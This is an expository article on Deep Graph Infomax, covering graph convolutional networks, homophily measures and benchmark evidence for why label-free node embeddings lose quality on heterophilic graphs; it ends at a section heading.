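# Deep Graph Infomax and heterophilic graphs: why label-free node embeddings lose quality when neighbours differ, and how far they can be relied on

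## Graphs, node embeddings and homophily

Deep Graph Infomax (DGI) computes node embeddings without using labels. Node embeddings are vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent one node of a graph. Veličković, Fedus and colleagues introduced the method in *Deep Graph Infomax* (2018) so that one could compute the vectors once and then use them as input for other tasks, such as sorting the nodes into classes. Embeddings of this kind do well on graphs whose connected nodes mostly belong to the same class, but their quality often drops on heterophilic graphs, whose connected nodes mostly belong to different classes.

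### Labels, embeddings and the linear probe

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Each node usually also has a feature vector, which describes that node alone, and a class label, which may be unknown. In Cora, one of the most popular test cases, the nodes are 2,708 scientific papers and the edges are citations. A paper's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it, and its label is one of seven research topics.

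Node classification is the task of predicting the missing labels from the features, the edges and the few known labels. For example, in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained their classifier on 20 labelled papers per topic, a total of 140 papers or about 5% of Cora. The classifier could also use the words and citations of all the other papers.

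Most real graphs have no labels, as Veličković and colleagues point out, and adding them costs money. Heavy reliance on labels also makes models fragile and prone to overfitting, according to *A Survey on Learning from Graphs with Heterophily* (Gong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). Self-supervised learning instead trains a model on a pretext task, an artificial exercise whose right answers come from the data itself, such as telling the real graph from a scrambled copy. Researchers hope that the encoder (the network that computes the embeddings) has to learn something about the nodes to do this, and that what it learns also helps with the tasks people care about.

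To find out whether it does, researchers use a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, compute an embedding $h_i$ for every node $i$, and train a logistic regression on the labelled nodes only. For class $k$ the probe has one weight vector $w_k$ and one constant $b_k$, and its predicted probability is

$$P(y_i = k) = \frac{\exp(w_k \cdot h_i + b_k)}{\sum_{m}\exp(w_m \cdot h_i + b_m)}.$$

The score is the share of held-out nodes that the probe classifies correctly. Veličković and colleagues trained their probe on 140 of Cora's papers, kept 500 for tuning and tested on 1,000. On PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers on diabetes, they trained it on 60 labelled papers.

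The classifier is deliberately limited to flat boundaries between classes, so a high score is mostly due to the embedding. A low score is harder to interpret. The embedding may have lost the class information, it may hold that information in an arrangement that no flat boundary can separate, or 60 labels may be too few to find the boundary. A sensible comparison also includes a feature-only classifier, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to show how well the node features predict the classes without the edges. If the MLP scores higher, using the graph made the result worse.

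Label-free methods fall into a few families. Random-walk methods such as DeepWalk and node2vec take many short random walks through the graph and train the vectors so that nodes appearing on the same walks get similar ones. Contrastive methods train an encoder to give high scores to genuine pairs and low scores to fake ones. DGI belongs to this family and gets its fake pairs from a scrambled copy of the graph. Bootstrap methods use no fake pairs. They train one encoder to predict the output of a second, slowly updated copy of it, which is given a differently altered version of the same graph. Masked-reconstruction methods hide some of the features or edges and train a network to restore them. These families overlap, since random-walk methods usually need randomly drawn pairs as negative examples too.

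### The graph convolutional network

Whatever the pretext task, the encoder is often a graph convolutional network (GCN), the architecture that Kipf and Welling introduced. Write $A$ for the adjacency matrix, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise, and $H^{(l)}$ for the matrix that holds one row per node after $l$ layers, starting from the features, $H^{(0)} = X$. One layer computes

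$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives every node an edge to itself. $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees, so its entry for a node with $d_i$ neighbours is $d_i + 1$. The rule is easier to follow for a single node:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \,\in\, N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\right).$$

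The layer takes the vectors of node $i$ and its neighbours $N(i)$, scales each one down according to the degree of its own node and that of node $i$, and adds them up. It then multiplies the sum by a learned matrix $W^{(l)}$, shared by all nodes, and applies a nonlinearity $\sigma$, often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One layer therefore mixes in the immediate neighbours, and a second adds the neighbours' neighbours.

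People call this step averaging, but it is an exact average only if all the degrees are equal. For a node with three neighbours, the node's own vector has weight 1/4. A neighbour with eight neighbours in total has weight 1/6, while a neighbour with no other connection has weight $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35, which is more than the weight of the node's own vector.

Kipf and Welling derived the rule by simplifying a more general filter on a signal $x$, $\theta_0 x - \theta_1 D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2} x$. Its two free parameters allowed training to give the neighbours the opposite sign to the node itself. To save parameters and limit overfitting, they set $\theta_0 = -\theta_1$. This matters for heterophily because a node and its neighbours then always enter with the same sign. The matrix $W$ multiplies the whole sum, so it can flip both signs together but cannot treat the node and its neighbours differently.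 The self-connections in $\tilde A$ come from a later step, which keeps values from growing or shrinking too much under repeated multiplication.

A two-layer GCN without its normalised adjacency matrix is an ordinary two-layer MLP, so comparing the two shows what the edges contribute. Luan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook*, trained both with labels on Cora, where the edges are citations. The GCN reached 87.8% accuracy and the MLP 76.4%, so using the citations added about eleven points.

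That gain depends on the kind of graph. A GCN layer makes the vectors of connected nodes more similar even before training, so Veličković and colleagues wondered whether random-walk objectives add any signal when the encoder is a GCN. Kipf and Welling had themselves warned that connected nodes need not be similar, when discussing older methods that penalise differences across edges.

### Measuring homophily

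Homophily is the tendency of connected nodes to share a label, as when papers mostly cite papers in their own field. Heterophily is the opposite tendency. For example, fraudsters mostly do business with honest users, social bots connect to people more than to other bots, and most edges in a dating network join a man and a woman. The similar word "heterogeneous" instead describes a graph with several types of nodes or edges, such as one containing both authors and papers.

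The simplest measure is edge homophily, the share of edges whose two ends have the same label. With $E$ for the set of edges and $y_u$ for the label of node $u$,

$$h_{\text{edge}} = \frac{|\{\{u,v\}\in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}.$$

Node homophily starts from single nodes. If node $i$ has $d_i$ neighbours and $s_i$ of them share its label, the local homophily of that node is $s_i/d_i$. Node homophily is the average of these shares over all $n$ nodes:

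$$h_{\text{node}} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{s_1}{d_1} + \frac{s_2}{d_2} + \dots + \frac{s_n}{d_n}\right).$$ Edge and node homophily usually lie close together. They part when well-connected nodes differ from the rest, because edge homophily counts a node once for every edge it has. A graph of Twitter users, labelled by whether they post hateful messages, has edge homophily 0.78 and node homophily 0.67.

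Both measures depend on the number of classes and their sizes. Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022) show this with a small example in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*. If every node has exactly one neighbour from each of $C$ classes, each node is equally connected to every class, yet both measures equal $1/C$, which is 0.5 for two classes and 0.1 for ten. Unequal class sizes distort the measures even more. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) built a graph of users of a question-and-answer site in which 97% of the nodes belong to one class. The graph's edge homophily is 0.84, almost entirely because of class size.

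Adjusted homophily subtracts the agreement that chance would produce. Imagine cutting every edge in the middle and joining the loose ends again at random. Let $D_k$ be the sum of the degrees of all nodes in class $k$. There are $2|E|$ loose ends, of which $D_k$ belong to class $k$, so a random edge joins two nodes of the same class with a probability of about

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{C}\left(\frac{D_k}{2|E|}\right)^2, \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h_{\text{edge}} - S}{1 - S}.$$

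The value is 1 if every edge joins nodes of the same class, about 0 if the edges ignore the labels, and negative if same-class edges are rarer than expected by chance. For the question-and-answer graph it is 0.02. Network scientists have long called this the assortativity coefficient. It also equals Cohen's kappa, the usual chance-corrected measure of agreement between two raters, if the labels at the two ends of each edge are treated as the two raters' judgements. *ASEHybrid* (2026), a paper on graph network design, uses it because raw homophily depends strongly on the number of classes and their balance.

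A square makes the arithmetic concrete. Label its four corners A, B, A, B in order round the edge. All four edges join an A to a B, so edge homophily is 0, and so is node homophily. Every corner has degree 2, which gives $D_A = D_B = 4$ out of $2|E| = 8$ loose ends. Chance agreement is therefore $S = (1/2)^2 + (1/2)^2 = 1/2$, and

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{0 - 1/2}{1 - 1/2} = -1.$$

No graph can score below −1, and most cannot get near it. If no edge joins nodes of the same class, the formula gives $-S/(1-S)$, the lowest possible score for that $S$. This minimum rises towards zero as $S$ shrinks. With $C$ classes that have equal shares of the loose ends, it is $-1/(C-1)$, which is −1 for two classes, −1/3 for four and about −0.06 for eighteen.

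This matters when reading the figures for the standard test graphs. Maji, Gaur and Durai (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Features*, computed both measures for seven of them. Cora and PubMed are citation graphs. In Roman-Empire, the nodes are the words of the Wikipedia article on the Roman Empire, an edge joins two words that follow each other or depend on each other grammatically, and the label is the word's syntactic role. In Amazon-Ratings, the nodes are products, the edges join products that people often buy together, and the label is the average review score in five bands. Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin are sets of university web pages joined by hyperlinks, with the labels student, project, course, staff and faculty; they are so small that results on them vary widely. The column for chance agreement is calculated from the other two as $S = (h_{\text{edge}} - h_{\text{adj}})/(1 - h_{\text{adj}})$.

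| Graph | Nodes | Classes | Edge homophily | Chance agreement | Adjusted homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 7 | 0.810 | 0.17 | 0.771 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 3 | 0.802 | 0.37 | 0.686 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 24,492 | 5 | 0.380 | 0.28 | 0.141 |
| Roman-Empire | 22,600 | 18 | 0.043 | 0.09 | −0.055 |
| Wisconsin | 251 | 5 | 0.178 | 0.30 | −0.173 |
| Cornell | 183 | 5 | 0.123 | 0.28 | −0.220 |
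| Texas | 183 | 5 | 0.061 | 0.27 | −0.294 |

Maji and colleagues rebuilt Roman-Empire from the article's text, so their version has 22,600 nodes, while the official file has 22,662. The official graph's adjusted homophily is −0.05. Other published figures agree less well. Luan and colleagues give Cornell an edge homophily of 0.30. They count 295 edges and Maji and colleagues count 277, but even if all 18 extra edges joined pages of the same class, Maji and colleagues' share of same-class edges would rise only to about 0.18. One of the two homophily figures is probably wrong.

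Roman-Empire has the lowest edge homophily of the seven graphs, but its adjusted homophily is only just below zero. Because it has eighteen classes, only about 9% of its edges would join nodes of the same class by chance, so its adjusted homophily cannot fall below about −0.10. Cornell's can fall to about −0.39. Both graphs have a bit less than half the same-class edges expected by chance, yet their adjusted values differ by a factor of four. An adjusted value near zero can therefore hide a strong tendency to avoid same-class neighbours, so it is safer to read adjusted homophily together with $S$. Amazon-Ratings, which benchmark collections classify as heterophilic, has slightly more same-class edges than expected by chance.

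Adjusted homophily also does not measure how well a neighbour's label predicts a node's own. For that, Platonov and colleagues proposed label informativeness in 2022. For a random edge with ends $\xi$ and $\eta$, it is $I(y_\xi, y_\eta)/H(y_\xi)$, the fraction of the uncertainty about one end's label that is removed by knowing the other's. It ranges from 0, if the two labels are independent, to 1, if either label determines the other. Cora scores 0.59, PubMed 0.41 and Amazon-Ratings 0.04. Roman-Empire scores 0.11, which is high for a heterophilic graph, presumably because grammar makes neighbouring words partly predictable. A word next to "the", for example, is often a noun and rarely another article. The measure ignores node features and treats each edge separately, so it misses patterns that appear only across a whole neighbourhood. It is 1 in the alternating square, because one neighbour's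 label determines a corner's own.

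## How Deep Graph Infomax trains an encoder

DGI's pretext task is to distinguish a real graph from a copy whose node features have been shuffled among the nodes. A simple classifier is trained on this task together with the encoder, which learns to produce embeddings that make the two graphs easy to separate.

### One round of training

For a single graph such as Cora, each training round starts by applying the encoder to the features $X$ and the adjacency matrix $A$, which gives one embedding per node, $h_1, \dots, h_N$. On the citation graphs, Veličković and colleagues used a single GCN layer as the encoder, with embeddings of 512 numbers (256 on PubMed, to save memory).

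DGI then corrupts the graph by shuffling the rows of $X$, which moves each feature vector to a random node but leaves every edge in place. The same encoder, with the same weights, computes a second set of embeddings, $\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_N$, from the corrupted graph. For example, if a paper on neural networks has neighbours on the same topic, its embedding in the real graph blends word lists from one field, while the embedding at that node in the corrupted graph blends word lists from randomly chosen papers.

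A readout function then condenses the real embeddings into one summary vector,

$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes each entry of the average into the range from 0 to 1. The corrupted embeddings get no summary of their own. A discriminator scores how well any embedding $h$ fits the summary,

$$D(h, s) = \sigma\left(h^{\top} W s\right),$$

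with a learned matrix $W$. The form is called bilinear because, before the sigmoid, it is linear in $h$ and linear in $s$. The loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a yes-or-no classifier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D(h_i, s) + \sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\bigl(1 - D(\tilde h_j, s)\bigr)\right).$$

Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and $W$ together, pushing the score towards 1 for real embeddings and towards 0 for corrupted ones. A discriminator that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each round uses a new shuffle, and on the citation graphs training stops after 20 rounds in a row without improvement in the loss. After training, $W$ and the summary are no longer needed, and the linear probe takes the encoder's output on the real graph as its input.

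Shuffling rules out two easy solutions. An encoder that ignored the edges would produce the same collection of embeddings for both graphs, in a different order. An encoder that ignored the features would have identical inputs for both graphs. In either case, no discriminator could bring the loss below 0.69, so the encoder has to pick up some relation between the features and the edges.

### The mutual-information argument

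"Infomax" refers to mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Veličković and colleagues adapted DGI from Deep InfoMax, a method for images that trains an encoder so that the encoding of each patch carries as much information as possible about the whole picture. The encoding should then capture what all the patches have in common, such as the kind of object in the picture. In DGI, the node embedding corresponds to the patch, because it describes a neighbourhood, and $s$ corresponds to the whole picture.

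A classifier can be used to measure how strongly $s$ depends on $x$. Its task is to distinguish pairs in which $s$ is the summary of $x$ from pairs in which $x$ and $s$ are drawn separately. If $x$ and $s$ are unrelated, both kinds of pair look alike and no classifier does better than guessing. The more easily a classifier separates the two kinds, the stronger the dependence. Binary cross-entropy measures this separation through the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

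Veličković and colleagues prove a lemma for a small idealised case. Suppose there are $K$ possible inputs, all equally likely, and the readout is deterministic and injective, which means that different inputs never share a summary. The best classifier accepts a pair whenever the summary matches the input. It then errs only on separately drawn pairs that match by luck. Half of all pairs are of that kind and a fraction $1/K$ of them match, so

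$$\mathrm{Err}^* = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p\bigl(s^{(k)}\bigr)^2 = \frac{1}{2K}.$$

With four inputs the error is 12.5%, but it rises to 50% if the readout gives every input the same summary. If the summary can take at least $K$ values, the summary with the lowest classification error also has the most mutual information with the input. A second theorem extends this to single nodes. It assumes that a node has as many possible neighbourhoods as there are graphs and summaries, and that the embedding can take no more values than that. The embedding with the lowest classification error then also keeps the most information about the node's neighbourhood.

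Veličković and colleagues offer this theory as motivation, and the citation experiments do not meet its conditions. Averaging is not injective, since different sets of embeddings can have the same mean. Cora is also a single graph, so $K = 1$ and the formula gives an error of 50%, because with one possible input there is no uncertainty for a summary to remove. The shuffled copies do not help, because DGI pairs every embedding, real or corrupted, with the same $s$. Even where the theorems apply, an encoder could maximise mutual information and still leave a linear probe with nothing it can use, because mutual information stays the same under any invertible transformation, including one that scrambles the data. Veličković and colleagues note that maximising information between the input and its summary is not enough to learn useful representations.

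### The 2018 results and the untrained encoder

DGI nevertheless did well. The table gives 2018 results as the percentage of test nodes that a linear probe classified correctly. CiteSeer is a third citation graph, with 3,327 papers in six classes. The untrained encoder is DGI's GCN layer with its random starting weights, and the last row is a GCN trained on the labels.

| Input to the classifier | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
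|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 47.9 | 49.3 | 69.1 |
| DeepWalk | 67.2 | 43.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepWalk with features | 70.7 | 51.4 | 74.3 |
| Untrained encoder | 69.3 | 61.9 | 69.6 |
| DGI | 82.3 | 71.8 | 76.8 |
| GCN trained with labels | 81.5 | 70.3 | 79.0 |

The encoder, trained without labels, beat the supervised GCN on two of the three graphs. But much of its improvement over raw features was present before training. The untrained encoder accounts for 21 of the 34 points gained on Cora and about 13 of 23 on CiteSeer. On PubMed, nearly all of the gain came from training.

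The pattern is stronger on the two other datasets, a graph of Reddit posts and a set of 24 graphs of interacting proteins from different human tissues, known as PPI. Scores there are micro-averaged F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. On Reddit, raw features scored 0.585, the untrained encoder 0.933 and DGI 0.940. On PPI, they scored 0.422, 0.626 and 0.638. On both datasets, the untrained encoder beat every unsupervised random-walk method in the comparison, and training added about 0.01.

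Later measurements on more graphs show a similar pattern. Copetti, De Grandis and Santambrogio (2026), in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?*, trained a two-layer GCN with 256 outputs using eight label-free methods and one shared recipe, and compared each result with its own untrained starting point. With a carefully regularised probe, DGI raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7% on Cora, from 57.7% to 65.2% on CiteSeer and from 74.1% to 78.8% on PubMed. On two graphs of Amazon products and a graph of co-authors in computer science, it changed accuracy by +0.3, −0.2 and +0.8 points. On ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph of 169,343 papers, it lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 66.8%. The DGI scores on Cora and CiteSeer are well below those of 2018, so the recipe probably did not suit DGI. Tuning the optimiser and learning rate recovered 2.1 and 3.4 points respectively. Untrained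 encoders also did well in *FastGCL* (2022), where a randomly initialised GCN reached 93.14% on the co-author graph, against 93.31% for BGRL, a bootstrap method.

The probe can badly distort the comparison between trained and untrained encoders. DGI's published code trains its linear classifier for only 100 steps on unscaled embeddings. With that probe, Copetti and colleagues found that DGI training raised accuracy on ogbn-arxiv by 16.6 points, whereas with the regularised probe it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. The trained and untrained embeddings differ in scale, and 100 steps are too few for the classifier to compensate for small inputs. Recomputing the untrained encoder's normalisation statistics, without changing its weights, raised its score under the short probe from 46.5% to 67.9%. Their encoders use batch normalisation, which the 2018 citation encoder lacked, and on the three small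 citation graphs the short probe lowered the untrained score by only one or two points. The 2018 baselines for those graphs are therefore probably about right.

An even simpler baseline uses no encoder. It mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours twice, using the GCN's fixed weights, and trains a classifier on the result. Copetti and colleagues got 82.0% on Cora, 72.3% on CiteSeer and 79.7% on PubMed this way, using whichever of two probes did better on validation data. None of the eight methods beat the CiteSeer score, even after tuning. But with the regularised probe alone, the scores fell to 71.5%, 46.8% and 75.1%, below DGI on all three graphs.

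### Were the test graphs homophilic?

Mixing neighbours' features helps most when neighbours are alike, as they mostly are in the three citation graphs DGI was tested on. Edge homophily is about 0.8 in Cora and PubMed, and Copetti and colleagues list 0.74 for CiteSeer.

Veličković and colleagues give no such figure for Reddit, but they describe how the graph was built. Each post is labelled with the community it appeared in, and an edge joins two posts if the same user commented on both. People tend to comment repeatedly in the communities they like, so most edges very likely stay within one community. The jump from 0.585 to 0.933 without training fits this.

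The usual measure of homophily does not apply to PPI, because each protein can carry several of 121 labels and an edge therefore has no simple "same" or "different". Biologists expect interacting proteins to share functions, and neighbours' features did help, but this is weaker evidence of homophily than there is for the other four datasets. PPI was also DGI's poorest result relative to supervised training, at 0.638 against 0.969. Veličković and colleagues attribute this to missing features, since over 40% of the proteins have none. No dataset in the 2018 paper was a clear case of heterophily.

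The citation encoder adds a node's own features and those of its neighbours into one sum, while each layer of the Reddit encoder keeps the node's own features separate from the neighbourhood average and concatenates the two results.

### Other ways to corrupt the graph

An appendix to the 2018 paper compares the shuffle with alternatives on Cora. One alternative keeps the features and flips each entry in the adjacency matrix with probability $\rho$, which deletes an existing edge or creates a missing one. At $\rho = 0$ the original and corrupted graphs are identical, so the discriminator has nothing to learn and accuracy stays at the level of the untrained encoder. Accuracy rises with $\rho$ and peaks while the corrupted graph is still sparse, but it never exceeds the accuracy achieved with the shuffle.

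The second alternative shuffles the features and also flips edges. It works best near $\rho = 1/N$, or about one flipped entry per node, and still works with far more. Dense corruption lowers accuracy slightly, which Veličković and colleagues attribute to less varied negative examples. At $\rho = 0.5$, for instance, each Cora node would have around 1,350 neighbours, so the corrupted embeddings would all be averages over half the graph and look much the same. Veličković and colleagues prefer shallow encoders for a similar reason, since each extra layer mixes the embeddings further.

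For the protein graphs, Deep Graph Infomax used a different training graph as the negative example instead of shuffling. DGI is fairly robust to how the negative example is made, at least on Cora, provided it differs enough from the real graph.

### The summary vector hardly varies

Zheng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Scaling Up Graph Contrastive Learning*, examined the summary vector on the three citation graphs. With DGI's activation function, the vector's entries were all about 0.50 and within 0.0015 of one another, so it contained almost no information about the graph.

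At the start of training, the sigmoid in DGI's readout gives a summary vector whose entries are all close to 0.5. The starting weights are random, with mean zero and variance $2/(F + F')$, where $F$ is the number of input features and $F'$ the size of the embedding. For Cora that is $2/(1433 + 512)$, about 0.001. In a paper with 20 words, each word has the value 1/20 after the usual normalisation. Multiplying these features by the weights gives entries with a typical size of $\sqrt{0.001/20}$, about 0.007, and averaging over many papers shrinks them further. Near zero the sigmoid is almost a straight line, $\sigma(x) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{x}{4}$, so even an entry of 0.007 comes out as 0.502.

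This calculation covers only the start of training. In measurements, the vector stays nearly constant afterwards, but Zheng and colleagues only conjecture why. They call the sigmoid a technical defect in DGI's published code, but the readout equation in the 2018 paper contains the same sigmoid, so the code does what the paper describes.

They then replaced the summary with a constant vector and varied the constant. On CiteSeer, accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 71.9% for every value they tried from 0.2 to 1.0. Only zero did real damage. This is what the discriminator's formula leads one to expect. Within a round there is just one $s$, so $Ws$ is a single vector $w$ that all nodes share, and

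$$D(h, s) = \sigma(h \cdot w), \qquad w = Ws.$$

The discriminator's score, $\sigma(h^\top W s)$, is a logistic regression on the embeddings $h$ with weights $w = Ws$. Since training can choose $W$ freely, it can reach any $w$ from any nonzero $s$. If $s = 0$, every node scores 0.5 whatever $W$ is, and the encoder receives no signal. On a single graph, the summary $s$ serves only to set $w$, even if its entries vary.

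Zheng and colleagues went on to remove both $s$ and $W$. They add up the entries of each embedding, pass the sum through a sigmoid to get a prediction $\hat y_i$, and train on all $2N$ real and corrupted nodes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\bigl(y_i\log\hat y_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i)\bigr),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a real node and 0 for a corrupted one. They call this group discrimination. With all other settings unchanged, it compares with the original as follows.

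| | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, DGI (%) | 81.7 | 71.5 | 77.3 |
| Accuracy, simplified loss (%) | 82.5 | 71.7 | 77.7 |
| Memory, DGI (MB) | 4,189 | 8,199 | 11,471 |
| Memory, simplified loss (MB) | 1,475 | 1,587 | 1,629 |
| Seconds per epoch, DGI | 0.085 | 0.134 | 0.158 |
| Seconds per epoch, simplified loss | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, so the simplified loss works as well as the original and takes much less compute. Accuracy does depend on how the embedding is reduced to a single number. A mean or a learned weighted sum worked about as well as the plain sum, but taking the largest entry cut accuracy on Cora to 71.4%, and taking the smallest cut accuracy on CiteSeer to 61.7%.

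If the summary is a constant that does not depend on the graph, genuine and independent pairs have the same distribution. The best possible error is then 50% and the mutual information between summary and graph is zero, so the 2018 theorems are uninformative about such a summary. Training instead maximises the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) between the distribution $P$ of real embeddings and the distribution $Q$ of corrupted ones, which pushes the two apart. The best score for an embedding $h$ is $P(h)/(P(h)+Q(h))$, and putting this into the objective gives $2\,\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) - 2\log 2$. The proof assumes the classifier can reach this score for every embedding, which a plain sum of the embedding's entries cannot do.

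Zheng and colleagues also argue that moving away from the corrupted embeddings brings the real ones closer to an ideal distribution. This is only an intuition. Embeddings can differ from shuffled data in many ways, and most of them need not help with classification.

I would not extend the constant-summary finding beyond the graphs used to test DGI. The estimate above relies on sparse, normalised word features, and dense features could give larger averages and a summary that varies more. Reddit and PPI also have more than one summary, because each batch or graph has its own.

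### What later work makes of it

Some papers accept the simplification, while others keep the older account. *Structure-Aware Group Discrimination with Adaptive-View Graph Encoder* (2023) treats it as established by proof and experiment, and objects only that two large groups are too coarse because relations among the nodes inside each group go unused. *Edge-Local and Qubit-Efficient Quantum Graph Learning for the NISQ Era* (2026) trains a quantum circuit with the full DGI loss, which it still describes as a lower bound on mutual information. Before Zheng's analysis, *Graph InfoClust* (2020) had tried to enrich the summary of the whole graph by adding summaries of clusters of nodes.

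An encoder can solve DGI's task almost perfectly through a shortcut and end up worse than it was before training. The best independent evidence for this came from a programming mistake. Copetti and colleagues at first encoded the real and corrupted graphs in separate passes, so batch normalisation rescaled each with its own statistics. On ogbn-arxiv the loss dropped below 0.001 by the second epoch, which means the discriminator was almost never wrong. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 33.7% on the resulting embeddings, compared with 53.3% on those from the untrained encoder. Once both graphs went through in one pass, the score rose to 52.9%. These were single runs that span several versions of the code, but the gap is large.

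Group discrimination may also have needed only one epoch on ogbn-arxiv partly because an untrained encoder already does nearly as well. Zheng and colleagues' full method reached 70.3% after one epoch, which took 0.18 seconds, while Copetti and colleagues' untrained GCN reached 69.2%. The comparison is inexact. Zheng and colleagues' method adds optional random changes to the graph, an extra network after the encoder and a final round of mixing over distant neighbours, whereas Copetti and colleagues used a different probe and no such final mixing.

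### Class information as a by-product

Neither version of the loss contains a label, so relabelling every paper in Cora, for example by publication year, would not change DGI's training or the embeddings it produces. Copetti and colleagues scored the same frozen encoders on two sets of labels for ogbn-arxiv. DGI training lowered accuracy in predicting the papers' subjects by 2.4 points and raised accuracy in predicting their publication years by 2.0 points.

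The embedding dimensions that solve the pretext task also seem to be largely separate from those that help classification. Veličković and colleagues found that some of the 512 dimensions on Cora were strongly biased, with clearly different values for real and corrupted nodes. When they removed dimensions one by one, starting with the biased ones, they could remove more than half before accuracy stopped being competitive with the supervised GCN. They guess that a few dimensions lower the corrupted nodes' scores, which lets the others encode similarities between real neighbourhoods.

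A theoretical result on whole-graph embeddings suggests the same. *Empowering Graph Invariance Learning with Deep Spurious Infomax* (2024) considers graphs in which one group of nodes reflects the factor that sets the label and another group reflects an irrelevant factor. If the second group is sufficiently larger, the embedding that maximises mutual information encodes the irrelevant factor, because the objective sums over nodes and a feature shared by more nodes contributes more to the total. The theorem concerns true mutual information, which DGI on a single graph does not maximise, so it applies to DGI only by analogy.

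DGI rewards any consistent relationship between a node's features and its neighbours' features. In a citation graph, that relationship is mostly shared vocabulary, and papers that share vocabulary tend to share a topic, which happens to be the label.

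## How much quality is lost on heterophilic graphs

Comparing DGI's accuracy on Cora with its accuracy on a heterophilic graph reveals little about the effect of heterophily, because some labels are harder to predict than others. For example, *Simple and Asymmetric Graph Contrastive Learning without Augmentations* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that on the same citation graph, ogbn-arxiv, DGI embeddings predict a paper's subject with 70.3% accuracy but its publication year, in five classes, with only 39.3%. The embeddings may represent the year badly, or words and citations may contain little information about it.

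Measuring the loss in quality requires a reference score on the same graph. The most basic reference is a classifier that uses only the node features. A network trained with labels gives a rough idea of how much class information a model can extract, and other label-free methods show what is possible without labels. Researchers can also build artificial graphs and vary only their homophily.

### DGI and other label-free methods

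*Less Is More* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) has the widest comparison, listing results for DGI and eleven other label-free methods on ten heterophilic graphs. Five of these are Texas, Cornell, Wisconsin, Roman-Empire and Amazon-Ratings. Squirrel, Chameleon and Crocodile are graphs of linked Wikipedia articles, labelled by monthly traffic in five bands. In Actor, an edge joins two actors who appear on the same Wikipedia page, and each actor's label is one of five groups based on the words in that actor's own entry. Arxiv-year is ogbn-arxiv with publication years as labels. The linear classifier trains on about half of the nodes, far more than the 5% usual for Cora.

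The median and best scores below exclude DGI. The three largest graphs have fewer than eleven scores each because some methods ran out of memory. The last column is calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Graph | DGI | Median of the others | Best of the others | DGI's shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 55.2 | 63.7 | 85.3 | 30.1 |
| Cornell | 45.3 | 53.0 | 71.4 | 26.0 |
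| Texas | 58.5 | 68.9 | 78.4 | 19.9 |
| Crocodile | 51.3 | 65.4 | 70.1 | 18.9 |
| Roman-Empire | 63.7 | 69.8 | 78.2 | 14.5 |
| Actor | 28.3 | 30.0 | 36.8 | 8.5 |
| Arxiv-year | 39.3 | 44.1 | 47.2 | 8.0 |
| Chameleon (filtered) | 42.6 | 39.5 | 46.0 | 3.4 |
| Squirrel (filtered) | 40.6 | 41.0 | 43.9 | 3.3 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 42.7 | 42.0 | 45.4 | 2.7 |

DGI trails the best method by about 3 to 30 points on the heterophilic graphs in the table. It is the worst of the twelve methods on Crocodile, but it beats the typical method on Chameleon and Amazon-Ratings. It also trails the best method on homophilic graphs, by about 2 points on Cora, 5 on PubMed and 6 on a graph of computer products sold by Amazon. So its shortfalls on the last three graphs in the table are no larger than those on some homophilic graphs.

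Comparing DGI with the best score is harsh, because that score is the highest of up to eleven noisy results. On eight of the ten graphs, it also belongs to the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, which trains a GCN and an MLP to agree. The median is less affected by both problems, and DGI's deficit on the three university graphs shrinks to 8–10 points if the median is the reference.

Several of the DGI scores are also older than the paper. Xiao and colleagues published exactly the same means and standard deviations for seven of the ten graphs in 2023. Those for Texas and Cornell already appear in *Decoupled Self-supervised Learning for Non-Homophilous Graphs* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The 2022 experiments trained the linear classifier on a random 60% of the nodes, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe fixed splits with 48%. The extra training labels should, if anything, have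 helped DGI, so this mismatch probably does not explain gaps of 20 points, but it does make small differences on these graphs hard to interpret.

The 2022 paper also includes two larger social networks, Penn94 and Twitch. DGI trailed the best method by 6.7 points on Penn94 and 2.8 points on Twitch. On Penn94 it also scored below DeepWalk, which doesn't use node features (53.7% against 56.1%).

### Classifiers that ignore the edges

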